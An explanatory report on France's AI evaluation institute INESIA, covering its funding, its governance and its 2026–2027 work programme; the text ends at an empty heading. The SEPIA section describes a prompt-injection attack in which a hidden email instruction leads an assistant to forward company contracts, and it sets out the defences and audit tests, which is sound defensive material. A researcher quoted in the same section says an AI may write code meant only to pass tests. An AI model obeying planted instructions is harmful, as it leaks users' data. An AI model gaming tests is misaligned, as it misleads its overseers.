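# France's AI evaluation institute INESIA and the €109 billion of AI investment announced in 2025

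## What did France announce in early 2025?

INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) is France's AI evaluation and security institute. The government announced it on 31 January 2025 as a grouping of existing public bodies to test AI systems and study the risks they pose. On 9 February, President Emmanuel Macron said on television that €109 billion of AI investment was coming to France. Political leaders, researchers and technology companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit over the next two days. Writers commonly describe INESIA as having no funding of its own, which invites a contrast with the €109 billion for building AI. Whether that contrast is fair depends on what each announcement consisted of, and on a few budget terms that are easy to confuse.

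### The order of events

The United Kingdom launched the world's first AI safety institute in 2023. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to work towards an international network of "publicly backed" institutes, as UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation network, described them. The network started work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with France among its founders. France did not yet have an institute, but it could join because the network also admitted "government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

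France announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. InDiplomacy (2025), drawing on the French foreign ministry, reports that Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, made the announcement, and that two government departments were to lead the institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the Prime Minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE). LNE (2025), the national metrology and testing laboratory and one of the four members, wrote of an official inauguration. However, Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), citing the economy ministry, reports that the government brought the members together "without creating a new legal structure". This matters a good deal for the funding.

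Two days later, the first provisions of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, took effect. In *The AI Race*, a lawyer's note for businesses, De Giovanni (2025) mentions the two dates together and treats the new institute as fulfilling a commitment France had made in Seoul.

On 6 February the government's interministerial committee on AI set out the third phase of the national AI strategy, which dates from 2018. François Bayrou, then Prime Minister, opened the committee's file by citing the sudden appearance of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and calling for a European awakening. The file, Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) ("Making France an AI power"), offers investors 35 sites suitable for data centres and introduces INESIA in a short box. The government had therefore presented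 AI investment and the institute as parts of one strategy before the €109 billion figure was made public. Bayrou also called the institute a European first, which is true only if the United Kingdom is not counted.

The same Thursday, the Tunisian outlet Managers reported, the United Arab Emirates announced plans to build a large campus of data centres in France. The project would later make up a good part of the total. A week of conferences and public events also began in Paris that day. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) records that during the week the agency, a member of INESIA responsible for national cybersecurity, presented several months of work with French and foreign partners on AI and cybersecurity.

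Macron announced the €109 billion total on Sunday 9 February, in an interview on the public channel France 2. Reuters' *France to invest 109 billion euros in AI, Macron announces* (2025) put it at $112.5 billion, to be invested "over the coming years". Macron compared it with Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had launched in January with plans to spend up to $500 billion. SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) quotes him as saying "it's the same ratio". The comparison roughly works per head of population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France, but both figures were planned investment rather than money already spent.

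The summit opened the next day at the Grand Palais, with India as co-chair. That evening, Macron thanked the investors in the room and described the €109 billion as private investment, foreign and French, in data centres, computing capacity and partnerships with large companies (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). His only timeframe was "the years to come". He did not mention INESIA. The heads of state and government held their plenary session on 11 February.

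### What is an AI safety institute for?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Names vary by country, and France's institute has "evaluation" and "security" in its title where the British one had "safety". Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describe themselves as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. They agreed to work together on research, common testing methods, interpreting test results, and bringing in countries at every level of development. These tasks don't include licensing, fining or banning, so the institutes report what a model does and leave other bodies to act on the findings.

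An institute like INESIA is useful because the companies that build AI models also test them, and they have an interest in the results. Without its own people to check, a government has to take the developer's word on whether a model can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, or whether it gives reliable answers in a medical setting.

Evaluation is structured testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, how reliably it works or how someone could misuse it. For example, InDiplomacy reported that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise to improve how institutes test models across several languages, including on cybersecurity. France supplied datasets for the cybersecurity part.

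To test a model across languages, specialists typically write a set of tasks, say 100 requests for help in attacking a computer system, and decide in advance what counts as a refusal and what counts as usable help. Translators then put the requests into each language. The testers run them all through the model, often more than once because its answers vary between runs, then grade the answers and compare the results across languages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model refuses 95 of the requests in English but only 70 in French. The developer's safeguards would then work less well in French, and a French authority that had relied on the English score would have been too confident in them. Most of the labour goes into writing and translating the tasks, because a badly written task or a loose translation produces a difference between languages that has nothing to do with the model.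 Providing a dataset is therefore a real contribution to such a test, even though no money changes hands.

INESIA's remit combines the evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment, with the kind of testing LNE has long done. LNE counts more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems over some 15 years. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle gave INESIA three fields: systemic risks that bear on national security, support for the enforcement of AI regulation, and the performance and reliability of AI models.

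### Budgets, envelopes and pledges

An institute that "has no budget" may be one that Parliament votes no money, one for which no document lists a sum, or one whose work nobody pays for. The first two can be true even when the institute's work is funded.

The most visible form of public money is a line in the finance law, the annual budget in which the French Parliament sets how much the state may spend on each programme in the coming calendar year. A body with its own line can plan its hiring around it, and outsiders can look up the amount, though it can still change. In an opinion on the 2026 budget that covers the SGDSN, the Sénat, the upper house, judged the 2025 allocation insufficient, noted that it had needed topping up during the year, and reported an overall rise of 6% in money and staff for 2026.

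With a multi-year envelope, the government instead announces a total for several years and then hands it out in pieces, usually to projects it selects along the way. France 2030, the state investment plan that provides much of France's public AI money, is an envelope of €54 billion over five years. That averages €10.8 billion a year, but any one programme may receive a lot, a little or nothing.

State spending can also differ from what was announced. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle put the first phase of the national AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, at €1.5 billion. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), later put it at about €1.3 billion and found that the state had not fully tracked the money. For the second phase, the committee's figure was €1 billion, while a report available from Vie publique, the state's public information site, puts state investment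 at €1.1 billion between 2023 and 2025. These gaps are modest, but if auditors had trouble tracking a programme of more than a billion euros, a few million inside a larger budget will probably be hard to find.

Dedicated funding for INESIA means money that a budget document or funding decision assigns by name to the institute or its programme of work, whether the money comes from a finance law or a funding envelope. Canada, for example, assigned C$50 million to the creation of an AI safety institute, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, according to FAP Canada's briefing on the Seoul summit, *Les prouesses technologiques de la Corée du Sud en lumière*. LNE wrote in February 2025 that INESIA was "supported by France2030" but gave no amount for that support.

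An in-kind contribution is staff time, computing or equipment that a member supplies from its ordinary budget. If an engineer at LNE spends half of her week on a joint test for INESIA, LNE pays her salary as before, and no document has to record any spending on INESIA. The work still costs LNE half her salary, and LNE gives up whatever else she would have done with that time. Outsiders can't easily tell how large in-kind support is. It also depends on the goodwill of the engineer's manager.

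The last category is the private investment pledge, a stated intention by a company, fund or foreign state to invest, which no parliament votes on. The investor may attach conditions, such as a building permit, a grid connection or enough customers, may spread the money over many years, and may change its mind. The wording is often loose too. The Edge Malaysia's *France to announce €109 billion in fresh AI investments* (2025) reports that Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, "plans" to invest €20 billion, and that the Emirati project would cost between €30 billion and €50 billion, a range as wide as Brookfield's entire plan.

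When the money is paid matters as much as where it comes from. Suppose two laboratories each announce €10 million in funding. The first receives €10 million a year for ten years, or €100 million in total, which is enough to employ 100 engineers throughout if each costs €100,000 a year. The second has a pledge of €10 million over the whole ten years, which is enough for ten engineers if the money arrives evenly. If the donor plans to pay most of it in the last three years, the second laboratory can hire almost nobody now.

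Macron named no final year for the €109 billion investment. Spread over five years, it would come to about €22 billion a year, and over ten years, about €11 billion a year.

### The question that the timing raises

Within two weeks, the French state presented €109 billion of investment and an institute with no published budget. The missing budget stands out because the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle gave amounts for many other measures in its file of 6 February, including €360 million for a network of AI research and training centres, €119 million to train health workers, and €6.9 million for a single project on language models in hospitals. The box on INESIA lists the institute's fields of work and foreign partners but gives no amount. INESIA's budget may be zero, or its funding may be in other organisations' accounts.

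The two announcements also differ in where the money comes from. The €109 billion is mostly private money that investors hope to earn back, though SiliconANGLE's breakdown of the total includes €10 billion from Bpifrance, the public investment bank. The state helped attract the investment largely by means other than cash, such as sites that a speaker in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, described as ready for investors to use. INESIA is a public service, and public bodies bear its costs whether or not it has its own budget line. If Brookfield decides not to invest in a data centre, that money therefore does not become available for testing models.

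INESIA and the €109 billion may still be connected in some other way, for instance if more data centres and more AI use leave the state with more to check. Readers cannot tell from the announcements alone what to infer from seeing the two together. That depends on who pays for INESIA's work and how much, and on how much of the €109 billion has actually been invested.

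## Why did France build its institute from existing agencies, and who runs it?

INESIA is a coordination body that directs work done by four existing organisations with their own staff. A think tank had proposed a similar arrangement a year earlier, and the four members were already working together when the government gave the group a name.

### Proposals and partnerships before 2025

At the first international AI summit, which the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023, 28 countries including France committed to identifying and evaluating the risks of AI. By the end of that year the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore had each announced a body to do the testing, but France had not. Milo Rignell's *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* ("For a French AI authority"), published by Institut Montaigne in January 2024, argued that the country was already late. Institut Montaigne is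 a Paris think tank whose member companies include Amazon, Google and the French arm of Microsoft.

Rignell pointed out that France had signed an agreement at the summit allowing a few governments to test the largest companies' models before release. To use that access, it needed people who could test them. He found several French bodies doing related work. LNE had a team and tools for evaluating AI, ANSSI certified the security of digital products, and the data protection authority, the CNIL, was supporting three AI projects through its regulatory "sandbox", a scheme for trying out new products under its guidance. In his view these efforts did not fit together, did not cover large general-purpose models, and lacked the staff and money to do so.

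Rignell proposed a solution in two stages. In the first half of 2024, the government would create an AI evaluation centre inside an existing organisation. He suggested LNE, which had about 15 AI evaluation specialists and a legal status that let it work with the state, companies and universities. Researchers from Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology, and other public laboratories would support the centre. It would test the most capable models, coordinate France's position on technical standards and help AI companies comply with the AI Act. Rignell wanted lasting funding for at least 50 to 60 full-time posts, mostly for testing.

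In the second stage, Parliament would pass a law turning the centre into an independent authority with regulatory powers over general-purpose AI. The model was nuclear safety, where France then had an independent regulator that made annual reports to Parliament and a separate technical institute with about four times the regulator's budget. Rignell conceded that the comparison was limited because AI did not yet have dedicated infrastructure or a direct industrial footprint in France.

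Institut Montaigne thanks several people close to the later institute whom it interviewed or consulted for the note: the national coordinator for AI, an adviser to the President, a project director at the DGE and Fabien Le Voyer, then deputy director of Inria's AI programme. It says the opinions in the note are not theirs. Officials had at least discussed the subject with Rignell before the government created the institute, though this doesn't prove that the government took its design from him.

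Le Voyer had become the programme's director by the time of the Paris summit. In an Inria interview, *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), he adds that Inria had held bilateral agreements for several years with LNE, ANSSI and PEReN, the state's technical expertise unit for regulating digital platforms. The four had been working on AI risks and evaluation for "over a year", so since early 2024 at the latest. Some of the cooperation was older. Inria's RegalIA project, which studies the algorithms of large online platforms and works with PEReN, dates from 2020.

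INESIA's members had also worked together before it was created. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), a joint analysis of the cybersecurity risks of AI, took months to prepare and came out in February, within days of INESIA's creation. ANSSI presented it during the week of the summit. Experts from Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed, along with the CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Cybersecurity authorities in Germany and Canada were among the foreign partners that co-signed the English version.

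France probably grouped existing agencies because that was the quickest way to have an institute before it hosted the next summit. The four public bodies already had agreements in place. According to Campus France, the government presented INESIA as a means for France to "play a full role" in the international network of institutes, which it had joined without having one. This explanation is an inference from the timing, since neither Campus France's account of the announcement nor Le Voyer's interview gives a reason for avoiding a new structure.

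### An institute without legal personality

Le Voyer was more precise than the government about the absence of a new legal structure, saying that INESIA "does not have legal personality", the status that lets an organisation sign contracts, employ people, own equipment or go to court in its own name. Companies have this status, and so do Inria and LNE.

If an AI developer agreed to let French testers examine a model before release on condition that they keep the results confidential, INESIA couldn't sign the agreement. One of its members, or a ministry on behalf of the state, would have to sign it, and the parties would then have to agree separately on which other members could see the results. If the work needed another engineer, a member would have to hire one on its own pay scale and within its own limit on posts. The test could still go ahead, but each step would need the consent of an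 organisation with other responsibilities.

The file *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* does not state INESIA's legal form in its text box on the institute. Bayrou's preface refers to the institute's "creation", so someone who read only that file could easily assume that INESIA has its own building, director and payroll. LNE, Inria and Campus France name no director in their accounts of the launch.

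According to the same file, the defence ministry did create a new AI agency in May 2024, the Agence ministérielle pour l'IA de défense (AMIAD). It employs 115 experts on the ministry's most sensitive uses of AI, including nuclear deterrence and intelligence. AMIAD develops tools for a single ministry with its own budget and chain of command, so it was simpler to set up than an institute that has to serve several ministries and many regulators. Still, AMIAD shows that the government could create a specialised AI body quickly when it wanted one.

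The arrangement looked the same a year later. In early 2026, *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026), in the trade publication LeMagIT, described an organisation steered by the DGE and the SGDSN, with the same four members. On 17 July 2026, French and German officials met in Bonn and agreed to cooperate more closely on testing advanced models. *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026), in the French business technology magazine Alliancy, lists the participants as the SGDSN, the DGE, the German AI Safety and Security Institute and the "future" INESIA. The article does not explain why it uses the word "future". It may be a mistake, since INESIA had existed for almost 18 months and had published a work plan, or it may reflect some intention to give the institute a more formal status.

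When new work needs a legal owner, one of INESIA's members takes it on. *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, from the public scientific information service LaLIST, reported on 1 October 2026 that Inria was launching a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. Le Voyer had said at the outset that one of INESIA's missions would be to consolidate a research programme under Inria's leadership.

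### Who leads and who does the work

The two lead departments have different jobs. The SGDSN prepares and coordinates the Prime Minister's decisions on defence and national security. The DGE designs industrial policy and is used to dealing with companies. LNE and Inria mention both departments together without saying which one decides if they disagree.

National security risks from advanced AI belong naturally with the SGDSN, and support for regulation with the DGE. LeMagIT reports that the DGE is to hold quarterly meetings to update the members on how the AI Act is being put into practice. According to LeMagIT, INESIA both takes part in a worldwide effort on AI risks and gives scientific help to those who enforce the rules. The departments also had some practice working on the same subjects. A minister told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, during its 2024–2025 session, that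 the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were all contributing to an update of the national strategic review, which sets out the threats France faces.

The SGDSN and the DGE probably have more control over some members than others. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, which can therefore give it instructions. PEReN and the DGE both work from Bercy, the economy ministry's headquarters. Inria and LNE are public establishments with their own management and plans, and LNE also sells testing services. The SGDSN and the DGE probably have to rely more on persuasion than on orders with those two.

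ANSSI brings knowledge of how attackers behave and a working system for certifying products, in which approved outside laboratories test each product against a published method. It is now trying to extend this approach to AI through SEPIA, a project it has led since 2025 with Inria, LNE, AMIAD and approved security laboratories. According to LeMagIT, the partners are listing the known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, and then plan to develop evaluations and penetration tests (attempts by specialists to break into a system) for outside auditors to carry out.

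Inria supplies researchers and access to universities, and has coordinated the research part of the national AI strategy since 2018. Karteek Alahari, its deputy scientific director for AI, said in the same interview as Le Voyer that teams around the world were studying evaluation "without an organized movement" while new models appeared every month. He also presented Inria as a neutral party that can work with anyone, which is useful in a body that will compare competing companies' products.

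LNE specialises in metrology, the science of measurement. For AI, this means writing tests that give the same result when someone else repeats them, and stating how large the error might be. LNE's more than 1,500 evaluations show long experience of this work, but they are weaker evidence of experience with frontier models, which Rignell had found missing from existing French efforts in January 2024. LNE had a method and a trained team, but still had to apply them to these much less predictable systems.

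PEReN contributes experience of studying digital platforms for regulators. Inria, its partner in RegalIA, builds tools that work out how companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices or rank offers. Testers of AI models face a similar problem, because they can often see what a system does but not why. PEReN is also working with ANSSI and Viginum, the state's unit against foreign online interference, on an open library for evaluating tools that detect AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

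Other public bodies can join a particular project without becoming members, as Viginum, AMIAD and the CNIL have done. Because the institute has no legally defined boundaries, it can bring in a new partner without an amendment to a statute.

### The case for a coordination body

In a note written a year before INESIA was created, Rignell made much of the case for using existing agencies. He argued that France did not need yet another public entity and should gather scattered expertise in an existing structure. He also favored starting this way because an independent authority would need a vote in Parliament, among many other steps, and AI was advancing too fast to wait.

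The argument from expertise is the better of the two. If LNE had about 15 people who knew how to evaluate AI systems, a new institute looking for 50 would have had to start by hiring some of them, which would have weakened LNE. Experienced testers are also more useful where they already have equipment and colleagues than in a new office where they have to start over.

The institute's broad remit strengthens this argument. Le Voyer said that INESIA differs from other countries' institutes because it works within the AI Act and looks beyond security. It is meant to provide metrics and testing protocols for all the systems the Act regulates, including those unrelated to chatbots. He cited Articles 8 to 15, which cover obligations such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. A system that sorts job applications, one that reads medical scans and a frontier model all raise different technical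 questions. None of the four members covers all of this alone, so even a separate institute would have had to turn to them regularly.

Other countries also used existing bodies. The United States placed its institute inside NIST, its standards and measurement agency, and Singapore's digital authority set up its country's testing scheme. Each had a single host. Rignell's centre would have had one too, with LNE running operations. France chose four members and two leaders, which spreads the expertise more widely but makes it harder to say who is responsible for a delay.

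Creating no new legal entity saved time in launching INESIA, but probably saved less in agreeing what it would do. The government launched the institute before the summit, so France avoided the embarrassment of hosting without one. But Rignell had wanted a centre by mid-2024, and LeMagIT calls the launch late. The members then took about another year to publish a joint plan for 2026 and 2027, though LeMagIT also says they were active in the meantime, and SEPIA began during that year.

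### The case against it

INESIA has no legal personality, which raises the obvious worry that nobody has to listen to it. In late 2026, Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, suggested in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that evaluating models will remain out of reach if developers refuse to share information such as the models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. His answer was to build scientific credibility, because developers will have a reason to talk to French researchers who have good tests of their own. This may well work with a company that wants to know its model's faults, but it is less promising with one that already knows them and would rather not disclose them.

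A stronger legal form would only partly have solved this. The AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, the job of supervising the most capable general-purpose models, and France has designated at least 16 national authorities to enforce other parts of the law. Rignell wanted his authority to supervise general-purpose systems directly, but a French law could not have given it powers that European law assigns to the Commission. A French law could, however, have created a permanent body with its own staff, able to sign agreements with developers and publish results without first getting six organisations to agree. France gave up that practical independence when it chose a coordination body, and this is a more serious loss than the lack of power to impose penalties.

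The second difficulty is that INESIA's members have competing priorities, since each already had a full workload before it existed. If attackers break into several hospitals in the same week, ANSSI has to send its specialists there, and a joint test of an AI model will wait. LNE has delivery dates to meet for its customers. In an interview, Sportisse called evaluation a lasting priority for Inria and cited its part in INESIA, but also listed AI for industry, AI for scientific research and AI that uses fewer resources as priorities. Rignell proposed 50 to 60 posts at a centre whose staff would have had no more urgent work. As a coordination body, INESIA can match that effort only if its members keep choosing to provide it.

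The last objection is that the DGE, which jointly leads INESIA, also works to attract AI investment. In the February 2025 committee file, the contact address for investors interested in the 35 data-centre sites is a DGE mailbox, and the file offers them a dedicated task force to help with any difficulties. The file also describes Mistral, the French model developer, as one of the companies that make France a leader in AI, and lists a Mistral project among those France 2030 supports. If INESIA found a serious flaw in a French company's model, the DGE would have a reason to want the result handled gently.

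Rignell foresaw a general form of this conflict. He wrote that governments want their countries to stay at the forefront of AI, which could tempt them to play down its risks and cut back on evaluation if safety began to slow progress. He concluded that an independent authority would suit AI better than an agency attached directly to the government, such as ANSSI. The SGDSN's role in leading INESIA does not resolve this concern. Its focus on threats makes it a real counterweight to an industry department, but both leaders answer to the same government.

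The DGE's role can be defended. It monitors the implementation of the AI Act, so regulators would need its help whoever led the institute, and testers who never speak to industry tend to write tests that nobody uses. Rignell's own centre would also have mixed the two roles, since it was to take on some of French AI companies' compliance costs, which he openly described as an advantage over large foreign competitors. INESIA's design creates a conflict of interest, but this does not show that the DGE has softened any finding.

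Rignell proposed to solve the problem with the independent authority, the second stage of his plan. INESIA resembles the first stage but lacks the dedicated posts he thought even that stage required.

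## What work does INESIA do?

In February 2026, a year after its launch, INESIA published a programme of work for 2026 and 2027, which contains eleven projects according to LeMagIT. Four support the regulators who enforce the AI Act, three deal with systemic risks, and the other four cover either performance and reliability or shared tools. In most of the projects, INESIA's members build what testers will need, such as datasets, methods and software, and few projects consist of testing a particular model. Building these resources first is sensible for a new institute, but the members could complete the programme without the public learning much about how safe any given model is.

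### Tools for regulators

INESIA's members are to give evaluation tools to the authorities that France designated in September 2025 to enforce the AI Act. Most of these authorities presumably know their own sector better than they know AI. An authority checking a system that sorts job applications, for example, would need a set of applications that experts have already ranked fairly, a program that feeds them to the system and records the answers, and a rule for how many errors are too many. INESIA can supply the applications and the program, but the authority has to set the rule itself, because how much error to tolerate is a legal and political question.

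The DGE's quarterly meetings on the AI Act also count as a project in this group, though they involve no testing. Named members lead the remaining two projects, SEPIA and a library for evaluating detectors of AI-generated content, and both have a fairly clear end product.

### SEPIA: from a list of attacks to an auditor's test

SEPIA, ANSSI's project on the security of AI products, covers systems that run on AI, including AI-based security products. The partners began with the catalogue of known attacks.

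For example, a company might use an AI assistant that reads incoming email and drafts replies. An attacker could send it a message with a hidden instruction to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. A useful entry in the catalogue would record what the attacker needs (here, only an email address), what they could gain and which kinds of product have the weakness.

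The partners then match each attack with defences. The company could filter incoming messages for suspicious instructions, or require an employee to approve anything the assistant sends outside the company. Attackers can get round the filter by rewording the instruction. Approval is a stronger defence, but it takes up employees' time, and after a few weeks they may approve everything without reading it. Developers can often remove a flaw from ordinary software outright, but most defences for a language model only make an attack succeed less often, so the catalogue is much more useful if it records how much each defence helps.

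Finally, the partners have to turn the entry into a test that an outside auditor can run. The auditor might send the assistant 200 emails, each with a differently worded instruction, and count how often a contract leaves the company. Suppose this happens six times without the filter and never with it. The filter probably works, but the attack could still succeed up to 1.5% of the time. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, comes from a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. If the true rate were 1.5%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could expect about 15 successes.

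Different laboratories also have to get the same result when they test the same product, and LNE's experience of measurement probably helps most with this. According to LeMagIT, ANSSI will probably certify the auditors. If it does, someone will have to decide what happens to a certificate when the supplier replaces the underlying model, which some suppliers do every few months.

Laurent Simon, who holds a chair in trustworthy AI at Bordeaux, objects to relying on tests at all. He spoke on 2 April 2026 at a hearing of Opecst, Parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. According to the minutes, *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA »* (2026), he argued that engineers know how to test programs that people write, but that an AI may write tangled code meant only to pass the tests, as first-year students do. He trusts only what has been proved, so he wants mathematical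 proof that the program does what it should.

At the same hearing, Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, Inria's deputy chief executive for science, gave an example of such a proof. French researchers have fully certified CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). But he said researchers had made little progress on guarantees for statistical AI, which includes language models. Nobody can currently prove that the email assistant will never obey a stranger. An engineer could perhaps prove that the code around it never sends a message without approval, so SEPIA's auditors may do best to test the model and ask for proofs of the ordinary software that restrains it.

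### The library for evaluating detectors

A detector is software that estimates whether a person or an AI system produced a text, image, sound or video. The library that ANSSI and PEReN are to build with Viginum's help would test these detectors rather than detect AI-generated content itself.

The testers first need material whose origin they know. LeMagIT expects them to use public content, probably from social networks, which is realistic but not labelled as human-made or AI-generated. They could generate the AI half of the sample themselves and take the human half from posts that predate generative AI. This solves the labelling problem, but old posts differ from new ones in subject and slang, so a detector might distinguish posts by their age rather than their origin.

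They then run each detector over the sample and count how often it misses AI content and how often it wrongly flags human content. One overall score would hide the fact that a detector may do well on long English texts but badly on short French ones, or fail when someone rewords a text or compresses a video. The results go out of date whenever a new generator appears, so the library needs maintenance for as long as anyone relies on it.

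The hardest part to explain to users is what a score means in practice, because this depends on how common AI content is. If *a* is the share of posts that AI wrote, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged posts that really come from AI is

*d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Among 10,000 posts, including 200 written by AI, it would catch 180 AI posts and also flag 490 that people wrote. Only 27% of its alarms would be correct. If AI wrote half of the 10,000 posts, 95% of its alarms would be correct. An analyst at Viginum who didn't account for how common AI posts are could easily mistake several hundred real people for a network of bots. Even a correct alarm would not show that a post was false or came from abroad.

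PEReN had already worked on the subject in *generated-text-detection*, a code repository it filed under the heading of the AI Action Summit. The repository may be a forerunner of the library, but nothing in its public listing connects it to the library. The listing also shows no licence. Others can generally read code published without a licence but have no clear right to reuse it, so the new library will need a licence to be open source.

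### Systemic risks and agents

The projects on systemic risks come closest to what people usually expect of an AI safety institute. One aims to provide an independent basis for claims about these risks. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic assess their models using their own methods. Outside researchers and Giskard, a French testing company, offer a more neutral view of some risks, such as the manipulation of information. LeMagIT wrote that outsiders generally had to take the developers' word on the most serious risks, which are offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

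INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and build test datasets. They have not promised to test each new frontier model as it comes out, which would be a much larger commitment.

Another project applies the same approach to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a mailbox. At the parliamentary hearing, Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris research laboratory Kyutai, said models had become more autonomous over the previous year as they learned to use outside tools. Gerbeau said agents raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation.

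Agents are harder to test than chatbots, partly because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent. Testers also need a safe environment for the agent to act in, with a mock mailbox, mock files and perhaps a mock bank account. They have to monitor the agent's actions as well as the outcome, because an agent could book the right flight but also delete a colleague's calendar.

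It is unclear whether France has settled what a good evaluation should measure. When journalists asked Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, about this in late 2026, he referred them to the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Alliancy reported that he said the real issue was how France could have its own criteria and test benches. He also said that few experts had foreseen how fast systemic risks would grow. That is a fair point about how quickly the field is moving, but it doesn't answer the journalists' question.

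His wish for France to have its own test benches may also conflict with INESIA's plan to make its testing tools open source. If the members publish a test's questions, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores become much less informative. But nobody else can check the results if the questions stay secret. A common compromise is to publish the method, the software and a sample of the questions, and keep the other questions secret. This suits INESIA reasonably well, since regulators mostly need the software, while developers will be more interested in questions they haven't seen.

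### Open challenges and shared equipment

The group on performance and reliability will organise challenges open to anyone working in AI, in France or abroad. In a typical challenge, the organiser defines a task, entrants submit their systems, and the organiser scores them all on examples it has withheld. This produces a ranking and a reusable dataset. In early 2026, INESIA's members still had to settle the details, including which "specific evaluation tasks" to choose.

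A challenge could cover many subjects, including how well developers measure their models' uncertainty. Gerbeau told the hearing that AI could not move beyond uses like advertising and social networks unless its makers offered guarantees and measured this uncertainty, and that the field was very far from doing so. If a system for reading scans reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 diagnoses, about 900 should be right. If only 700 are, doctors will trust it too much, even though that score might win a contest judged only on accuracy.

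A separate working group serves all three groups. It will follow new research on evaluation, hold annual scientific meetings, and build the software and hardware on which members run their tests, including datasets, scripts and rankings of models and agents. The rankings are the part of the programme most likely to give the public results about named products. The shared equipment may matter more in the long run, because without it LNE and Inria could each build a testing system and later find that they can't compare results.

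### What have INESIA and its members delivered?

The roadmap is the clearest document INESIA has published in its own name. LeMagIT does not credit the institute with any published model evaluation. France supplied datasets for the multilingual joint test, but this does not amount to a French assessment of a model.

INESIA's members did more under their own names. Around the Paris summit, ANSSI (2025) organised an exercise on the cybersecurity risks of AI systems at Campus Cyber, a centre for the French cybersecurity industry. Public and private organisations worked through 11 guiding questions. In its review of the exercise, ANSSI counts 57 press articles as a sign of wider awareness of the risks. That figure measures publicity, and judging the exercise itself would require knowing what the participants changed afterwards. ANSSI also published its February 2025 risk analysis under its own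 name.

The 1,500 evaluations that LNE cites predate INESIA and belong to LNE alone. LNE does use the institute's name abroad. The organisers of a Singapore conference in April 2025 listed Agnes Delaborde, who heads AI evaluation at LNE, under both LNE and INESIA. Her conference profile, SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), puts her team at fifteen engineers and PhDs, plus students and trainees. Institut Montaigne had given about the same number for LNE in January 2024. INESIA was only three months old at the time of the conference, too new to have changed the team's size, but its representatives in Singapore were evidently LNE's existing specialists.

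Inria's €13.5 million research programme on evaluation, which LaLIST reported in October 2026, makes attribution harder still. Gerbeau had told Parliament that INESIA "contributes" to it, so a paper from the programme could fairly carry Inria's name, INESIA's or both.

How much INESIA has done therefore depends on what is counted. A fairer count would include only work that would not have happened without it. Counting everything its members produce on AI would include work that began years earlier, and counting only documents with INESIA's name on them would understate its contribution, because a coordination body has no staff to write them. The shared testing equipment and the supply of common tools to 16 regulators fairly clearly depend on INESIA. SEPIA is a less certain case, because ANSSI might have led a similar project anyway with laboratories it already approves. By this measure, most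 of INESIA's value still lies in work that its members have planned but not finished.

### A roadmap without dates

This makes the timetable important, and LeMagIT criticised the roadmap for being vague about it. The most important deliverables have no public date. In a press release accompanying the roadmap, Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, said the institute now had a "clear and ambitious" course. LeMagIT reports no response to its criticism.

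In LeMagIT's view, INESIA was no longer really late, because the European Commission was in effect postponing full application of the AI Act and France had been slow to choose its authorities. At that point, companies still had to meet the rules for high-risk systems by 2 August 2026. Digital Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and SAP, wanted a delay because the technical standards would not be ready.

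An amending law of July 2026 gave the companies their delay, moving the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). INESIA gained 16 months before the earlier deadline. But the roadmap runs to the end of 2027, so a tool that the members finished in the last week would reach regulators after some of the rules had taken effect, and the regulators would also need time to learn to use it.

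The members can reasonably leave some work without deadlines. Nobody knows when researchers will find a reliable way to test agents, and an invented date would be worse than none. The members have less reason to omit dates for SEPIA's catalogue of attacks or a first version of the detector library, which are ordinary work for experienced teams. Without these dates, outsiders can't tell whether a project is late until the two years are over.

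### Work with other countries

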